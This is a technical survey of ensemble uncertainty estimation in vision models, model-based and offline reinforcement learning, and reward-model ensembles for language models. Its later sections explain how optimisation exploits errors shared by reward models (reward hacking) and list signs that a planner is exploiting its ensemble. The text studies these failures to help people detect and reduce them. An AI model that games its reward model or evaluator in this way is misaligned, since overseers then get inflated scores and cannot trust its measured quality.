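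*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) proposes GAPA, which needs a single pass and runs almost as fast as the unmodified network. The paper compares it with deep ensembles, SNGP and several methods that make only the last layer Bayesian. GAPA's uncertainty rose as test images were rotated further from their training orientation, and at large rotations its NLL was lower than that of most of the alternatives. Rotation is a continuous shift of the kind that Postels and colleagues wanted tested, but it is much simpler than a change of hospital or camera.

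A pretrained network with no distance constraint can still suffer feature collapse. The Gaussian-process head on satellite encoders halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, and it could respond to cloud only through changes in the encoders' features. Fort and colleagues' vision transformers, however, gave excellent Mahalanobis scores without such a constraint, probably because broad pretraining had trained them to represent many more distinctions than the final task required.

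*Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) tests distance awareness directly for fixed encoders of time series, such as sensor readings. It compares the uncertainty of three encoders on eight datasets with a statistical measure of each dataset's distance from the encoder's source data. Uncertainty generally rose with distance for two of the encoders, though not for every pair of datasets. For the third, trained on acoustic data, uncertainty soon levelled off as distance increased, and it was lower on two datasets from outside its source than on the source data. The method draws 50 samples per estimate, so it doesn't save compute over an ensemble either.

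### Choosing between them, or combining them

A developer who can run several networks can build an ensemble from distance-aware members. In the CIFAR-10 table, an ensemble of SNGPs had less than half the ECE of an ordinary ensemble on corrupted images and better AUROC on both unfamiliar datasets. But on CIFAR-100, its ECE on corrupted images was no better than a single SNGP's. On clean ImageNet images, averaging raised ECE from 0.013 to 0.039, so an SNGP ensemble, like any other, needs a temperature fitted after averaging.

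Data augmentation can improve an SNGP with less compute than ensembling. A single SNGP trained with AugMix had an ECE of 0.026 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and a far-OOD AUROC of 0.976, both better than the ensemble of SNGPs trained without it. AugMix's distortions resemble the test corruptions, so the gain may be smaller for other shifts.

A deep ensemble is the better choice when accuracy matters most, when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the familiar ones, or when the developer can't change the architecture. SNGP suits devices that have time for only one forward pass and need usable probabilities as well as a warning about unfamiliar inputs. DDU suits systems that reject unfamiliar inputs outright and receive many ambiguous ones, provided the network has residual blocks. DUQ is hard to recommend now, because it takes about as long to train as five networks and SNGP and DDU generally do better.

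None of these methods detects an unfamiliar input that closely resembles the training data. A distance-aware network trained on handwritten digits would probably read the letter "I" as a 1, as the ensemble did. Distance awareness corrects the confidence that ordinary networks gain far from their training data, but it doesn't correct their confidence in inputs close to that data.

A developer can check for feature collapse before choosing by repeating the earlier test that leaves some known classes out of training, this time scoring each input by its distance to the nearest training example in feature space. If most inputs from the left-out classes pass the usual 95% threshold, the features have lost the information that distinguished those inputs from the training data, and a Gaussian process or density model fitted to those features can't recover it. The developer then has to retrain with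 a constraint, start from a network with broader pretraining, or use an ensemble whose members learned different features.

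## Using ensemble uncertainty inside planners and learned policies

A planner chooses its own inputs, whereas those discussed so far came from an experimenter or from ordinary use. It uses a model to predict the outcomes of many possible plans, then carries out the plan with the best prediction. A plan can have the best prediction because it is good or because the model overrates it, so the search favours inputs on which the model is too optimistic. Averaging several networks removes some of this optimism but not the errors that the networks share, and the search then concentrates on those.

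### A thousand worthless plans

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, each with a true value of 0. Five ensemble members each predict a value for every plan. Each member's error is the sum of a part shared by all five members and a private part. Both parts are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and independent from plan to plan.

Averaging the five predictions reduces the variance of the private part to 1/5, so the averaged error has variance 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 and standard deviation 1.095. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian is 3.24 on average, so the top-ranked plan has a predicted value of about 3.24 × 1.095 = 3.55. The shared part accounts for five sixths of the variance, so it also accounts for five sixths of this error, about 2.96.

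| Members | Apparent value of the chosen plan | Shared error in it | Private error in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 3.55 | 2.96 | 0.59 |
| Endless | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |

Adding ensemble members lowers the chosen plan's apparent value but raises the error that all members share on that plan, because the search has less member-specific error to select. Disagreement among members does not help detect the error, since the variance among the five predictions averages 0.8 on both the chosen plan and a random one. The two match because, with Gaussian errors, the spread of the predictions is independent of their average.

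Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general formula. If $J$ members have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

In the example, $\sigma^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, so the five members are equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a search picks the best of $K$ candidates, the expected overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Here the bound is 4.07 and the actual value is 3.55. The overstatement keeps growing slowly as the search gets larger, averaging 1.69 for ten plans and 5.33 for a million. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, as with classifiers, the shared part can't be determined from the members' predictions alone.

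An ensemble still helps the planner choose better plans. If the plans' true values have a standard deviation of 1, the planner chooses a plan worth 1.87 on average with a single network, 2.19 with five members and 2.29 with infinitely many. The best available plan is worth 3.24. Averaging therefore reduces the overstatement of the chosen plan's value much more than it improves the choice.

### Planning while collecting new data

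In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward. Model-based methods train a dynamics model and then try out actions inside it. The dynamics model predicts the next state of a robot or other system from its current state and an action.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced a method called PETS, which maximises the expected reward over the next $T$ steps:

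$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \; \sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T} \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_\tau, a_\tau)\right]$$

Here $s_\tau$ is the state and $a_\tau$ the action at step $\tau$, and $r$ is the reward. The method works as follows:

1. Train five networks, each on a random resample of the transitions recorded so far, to predict a mean and a variance for the next state.
2. Propose many action sequences.
3. For each sequence, simulate 20 copies of the current state. Each copy moves forward through one of the networks and receives random noise of the size that network predicts.
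4. Average the total reward over the copies, and propose new sequences near the best ones.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, record what happens and plan again from the new state.

PETS averages the rewards its networks predict for a plan, with no penalty for disagreement. A plan that earns 10 according to one network and 0 according to the other four therefore scores 2. On a simulated running robot, PETS matched the eventual performance of methods without a dynamics model, with 8 times less data than one of them and 125 times less than another.

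Chua and colleagues also compared dynamics models, and ensembles of networks that predict their own variance did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart. Single networks that predict their variance came second, followed by ensembles without predicted variances, then single networks without them. As in the original regression experiments, much of the gain came from learning the variance. How the planner carried uncertainty through the simulation mattered less.

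In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) used an ensemble to train a policy, a network that chooses an action for each state. They found that a policy trained inside a single learned model moved towards states where the model had little training data. By the end of a round of training on a simulated swimmer, the predicted return (total reward) had risen while the real return had fallen. Ordinary checks against overfitting didn't prevent this, because held-out data measure the model's accuracy only on states like those already recorded, and the policy moves away from those states during training.

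Their method, ME-TRPO, uses a deep ensemble of dynamics models in two ways:

- **Simulation.** At every simulated step, a randomly chosen member predicts the next state. With five members, a policy that needs one particular member's mistake at two successive steps gets it in only one simulation out of 25.
- **Stopping.** After every five updates, each member predicts whether the new policy beats the old one. Training continues while more than 70% of them predict an improvement, which means at least four out of five. A small number of failed checks is allowed before the method stops and collects new data.

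ME-TRPO matched the performance of methods without a dynamics model using about 100 times less data, and its performance kept improving as the ensemble grew from 5 to 10 to 20 members. Using the mean or median of the members' predictions at each step worked worse than picking a member at random, and on one robot performance declined late in training. The mean or median acts as a single fixed model, so a policy can adapt to it.

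Both methods use new trials to correct errors that all ensemble members share. When the search finds an action whose reward every member overestimates, the robot tries it and receives less reward than predicted, and the next round of training includes that result. This is acceptable in a simulator, where a failed trial does little harm.

### Planning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy only from existing records, such as logs of past driving or medical treatment. If every ensemble member overrates an action, no new trial can correct the error, so offline methods make their estimates more pessimistic.

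Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

In this formula, $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ estimates the error in the model's prediction of the next state, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong prediction at one step affects only the value of later steps, which is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Therefore, if $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the penalised return of any policy is a lower bound on its true return.

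This gives a guarantee for the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the penalised return. Write $\eta$ for true return, $\tilde\eta$ for penalised return and $\epsilon(\pi)$ for the discounted sum of $u$ along the path that policy $\pi$ takes in the model. Then, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi)$$

The left-hand step is the lower bound, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the penalty. In the right-hand step, the model can understate the return by up to $\lambda\epsilon(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts another $\lambda\epsilon(\pi)$. If the behaviour recorded in the data earns 50 and its total penalty $\lambda\epsilon(\pi)$ is 2, the learned policy earns at least 46.

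The guarantee depends on knowing the true error, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover their practical estimate. That estimate is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts for the next state, so it doesn't measure disagreement between members. Chua and colleagues had warned that these predicted variances take arbitrary values on inputs outside the training distribution. The theoretical $\lambda$ also penalizes error very heavily. With a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it equals 99, so an error estimate of 0.01 would cancel almost the whole reward for a step. Yu and colleagues instead tune $\lambda$, which is difficult when nobody can run trials.

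Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use disagreement directly. They train a deep ensemble of four dynamics models and compute the largest distance between any two predictions:

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

Here $f_i$ is the next state that member $i$ predicts. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the model treats the state and action as unknown and moves the simulated robot to a halt state, where it stays and receives a large negative reward at every step. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is about −100. MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, whereas MOReL halts the robot permanently.

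MOReL's theory bounds how much the pessimistic model can overestimate a policy's value. Apart from errors in the starting states, the overestimate is at most $2\gamma R_{\max}\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty per step and $\alpha$ limits the model's error on every known state and action. With $R_{\max} = 1$, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound is 198, almost the full width of the range of possible policy values (−100 to 100). Reducing the bound to 10 requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.0005. A threshold on ensemble disagreement can't guarantee any $\alpha$, because it misses errors that the ensemble members share.

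The methods still worked well in simulation. The table shows their scores on the one-legged hopper robot from the D4RL benchmark, where 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

| Source of the recorded data | Copying the recorded behaviour | Learned model, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.6 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 |
| Partly trained policy | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
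| Training history of a policy | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| Mixture with expert behaviour | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |

MOPO beat the same algorithm without a penalty on 11 of 12 robot and dataset combinations. On the other, shown in the bottom row, it scored far below a policy that merely copied the data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes this failure as common, with MOPO often unable to recover expert performance even when the data contain it. Averaged over the 12 combinations, MOReL scored 64.4 and MOPO 36.6, but the hopper results raise MOReL's average, and it scored below MOPO on all four half-cheetah datasets.

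Kidambi and colleagues also ran their planner, MOReL, without the halt state. It often did as well as earlier offline methods, but on several robots its real performance fell after a few hundred updates, which they attribute to over-exploitation of the model. With the halt state, learning was stable and the policy's value in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded its real value. Pessimism can't make up for missing data, though. On a four-legged robot, MOReL scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from random actions.

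A policy can also do better by leaving the data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah running and changed the reward so that it had to jump. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded attempt and 2,971 for the unpenalised model. On a second task, in which a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, MOPO narrowly beat the best method without a dynamics model, 2,531 to 2,333.

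Later work has kept the basic design. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulations when they enter unknown regions, and shows that this is equivalent to planning in a MOReL-style model without the large negative reward.

### What the penalties measure

A penalty helps if it is large where the model is wrong. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared ensemble penalties with the true error of the dynamics model and with the distance from a simulated state and action to the nearest recorded one. The penalties were good at identifying model error but less accurate at identifying distance from the data. Identifying model error is more useful for a planner, because the study found that error doesn't necessarily grow with distance. The study suggests that offline model-based methods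 may succeed because they generate states that are unfamiliar but correctly predicted.

These comparisons don't remove the problem of search, which can exploit errors in the penalty as well as in the prediction. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 worthless plans are unfamiliar, with errors as before, and both parts of the error are ten times smaller for the other 500. The planner subtracts five times the standard deviation of the five predictions. This lowers the scores of unfamiliar plans by about 4.2 on average, more than the 3.55 originally predicted for the best-looking of the 1,000 plans. But the five predictions happen to be close together for some plans, so about four of the 500 unfamiliar plans will still have a positive score, and the planner will usually choose one of them. With ten members, fewer than one unfamiliar plan on average has a positive score, because the predictions are less likely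 to agree by chance. An ensemble big enough for scoring ordinary inputs may therefore be too small for a search.

Value estimates can be over-optimistic even when the dynamics model is perfect. MOPO starts short simulations from recorded states and trains a value network, which estimates future reward, on the results. If the policy reaches a state only at the last simulated step, MOPO uses that state's estimated value to update the step before but never simulates an action from it. The estimate is therefore an uncorrected extrapolation, and the policy can learn to head for that state. Sims and colleagues argued in 2024 that these edge-of-reach states, rather than model errors, account for the failures of such methods. If they are right, the uncertainty penalties may help partly for a reason other than the one used to justify them.

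### Ensembles of value functions

Other offline methods learn only a value function, $Q(s,a)$, instead of a dynamics model. It estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target, the observed reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next action. The policy picks that action because its estimated value is high, so the target is too high for the same reason that the estimated value of the best of 1,000 plans is. Further training passes this error back to earlier states.

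*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SAC-N, a remedy from 2021 that trains $N$ value functions and uses their smallest estimate in the target. If the estimates follow a Gaussian distribution, taking the minimum is like subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from their mean. The multiple is 1.54 for 10 networks, 2.51 for 100 and 3.04 for 500, so adding more pessimism this way soon requires many more networks.

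*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) instead introduces EDAC, a method that adds a term to the training loss to discourage similarity among the value networks. EDAC needed up to 90% fewer networks than the plain ensemble and matched or beat the best methods of the time on various datasets. The estimates of 10 networks must spread 1.6 times as widely as those of 100 to give the same pessimism.

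Training every network in the ensemble on the minimum of their value estimates adds pessimism at every step and erases the disagreement that justified it. Suppose two networks value the next state at 10 and 14, and the reward in between is zero. If each network trains on its own estimate, they learn values of 10 and 14 for the previous state (ignoring the discount). If both train on the shared minimum, both learn 10, although their uncertainty about the future hasn't changed. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) argues that independence among the members matters for estimating uncertainty in this setting. With independent targets, each network gives a separate estimate of the whole future, and the developer can apply the pessimism once, when the policy chooses an action.

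### Reward models learned from human preferences

Developers of language models use a similar set-up. They train a reward model to predict people's choices between pairs of responses, then optimise the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. A simpler form of optimisation, best-of-$K$, generates $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Both methods can produce responses that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking or overoptimisation.

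A developer can replace a single reward model with an ensemble and average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues ran two early studies of such ensembles. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, ensembles often reduce overoptimisation, but models built from related data, architectures and preference signals share errors that optimisation can exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues found that diversity introduced before fine-tuning on preferences helps more than diversity introduced only during it. Some types of bad response still scored well with every member. *PIRA* (2025) also describes the protection from ensembles as partial.

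Afrin and Shihab ran their own test, comparing all 31 possible panels of one to five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and the panels were compared on 120 held-out problems. The five-model panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's quality by 0.107 on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1 (interval 0.080 to 0.139). As in the 1,000-plan example, averaging reduced the overstatement more than it improved the choice.

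The panel still selected answers poorly. It picked a correct one on 10% of the problems, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct on about 37% of them. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting the models by the covariance of their errors each reached 10.8%, but the difference from the plain average was well within chance. The language model answered only 3% of the problems correctly, and all the problems came from one collection, so these results are weak evidence about stronger systems.

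In a separate test, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.56. Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned model, and they prove that noise in such a reference cannot be distinguished from error shared by the whole panel, so the true correlation may be lower. They also devised a statistical certificate to bound the overstatement, but it gave no useful bound with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000.

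If a search adapts to earlier scores, their bound on overstatement holds only if the panel's errors remain as well behaved after each adaptation. The bound doesn't cover a language model that trains against the panel over many rounds, because this training changes the kind of responses the reward models score and may break that condition.

Developers often save compute by sharing most of the network among the reward models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), one design uses a shared network with several linear output layers, but a later comparison found that ensembles with separate low-rank adjustments to the weights resisted reward hacking better. Members that share fixed features probably have little room to differ, as with the satellite-image classifiers described earlier. *UMM-RM* also lists an alternative that needs less compute, averaging the weights of several reward models into one, which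 improved reliability on unfamiliar data. Because this leaves only one network, the developer can no longer measure disagreement among the models.

A developer can also limit the optimisation itself. A typical objective combines the ideas:

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{disagreement} \;-\; \beta \times \text{divergence from the original model}$$

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) includes the uncertainty term in language model training and estimates it from an ensemble or from prompts. The divergence term keeps responses close to the reward models' training data, so it limits errors the reward models share as well as errors specific to one of them. *PIRA* reports that such constraints often leave much of the language model's potential unused.

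### Safeguards that don't rely on agreement

Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, compared several ways to detect a bad prediction before a robot acts on it. A neural network predicted where a car would go over the next 30 time steps. A second predictor, which assumed that drivers plan to make progress, avoid collisions and obey stop signs, was less accurate on familiar traffic but much steadier under shift, so the task was to decide when to switch to it.

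One rule switched when the five members of a deep ensemble of such networks disagreed about the car's final position. Another used a small classifier trained to recognise bad predictions, with the network's largest errors on its training data as examples. A third compared the real car's path with the prediction for five time steps and switched if they differed. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual paths, in metres.

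| Rule | New roundabout exits | New maps | Noisy position data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the network | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Always use the planning-based predictor | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Switch when five networks disagree | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
| Switch when the classifier flags the prediction | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Switch after watching for five steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |

Switching away from the network when the ensemble disagreed was much better than always trusting the network, but in two of the three tests it was worse than never using it. The five networks often agreed on a wrong prediction. The classifier did better because its input included the prediction itself, so it could learn that a path leaving the road or ignoring a stop sign is usually wrong. It would miss plausible-looking errors. Sun and colleagues used simple predictors, found that the ensemble's results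 depended heavily on how they measured disagreement, and didn't test whether better predictions improved the robot's own driving. They still recommend that every system monitor for departures from the prediction as a fallback, alongside a faster check.

Another safeguard is to search less intensively. In the version of the example where true plan values vary, picking at random among the top 100 plans, instead of taking the best, cuts the average overstatement from 2.62 to 1.42, but it also lowers the true value of the chosen plan from 2.19 to 1.18.

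Several signs show that a planner or policy is exploiting its ensemble:

- **Predicted and real returns move apart.** This was the pattern in Kurutach and colleagues' swimmer. An operator who can run a few trials should plot both returns as training proceeds.
- **A wider search raises the prediction but not the result.** In the example, going from 10 plans to 1,000 raises the chosen plan's apparent value from 1.69 to 3.55 while its true value stays at 0.
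- **A model from outside the ensemble gives the chosen plans much lower scores.** A sixth member trained in the same way is a weak check, because it shares the shared error. It would value the chosen plan at 2.96 on average and so expose only 0.59 of the overstatement. A model with independent errors would value it at 0.

Low disagreement on the chosen plans isn't a sign of safety, since a planner that penalises disagreement selects for it.

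The trials have to use plans that the search selected. In the example, the ensemble's errors on randomly chosen plans average zero, so a test on random plans would show no bias. If an operator instead repeated the search on ten fresh sets of 1,000 plans and tried each winner, the average outcome would be about 0, compared with a prediction of 3.55. With random variation of standard deviation 2 in the outcomes, the standard error of that average would be about 0.6. Ten trials would therefore be enough to expose the error, including the part that disagreement among ensemble members cannot reveal.
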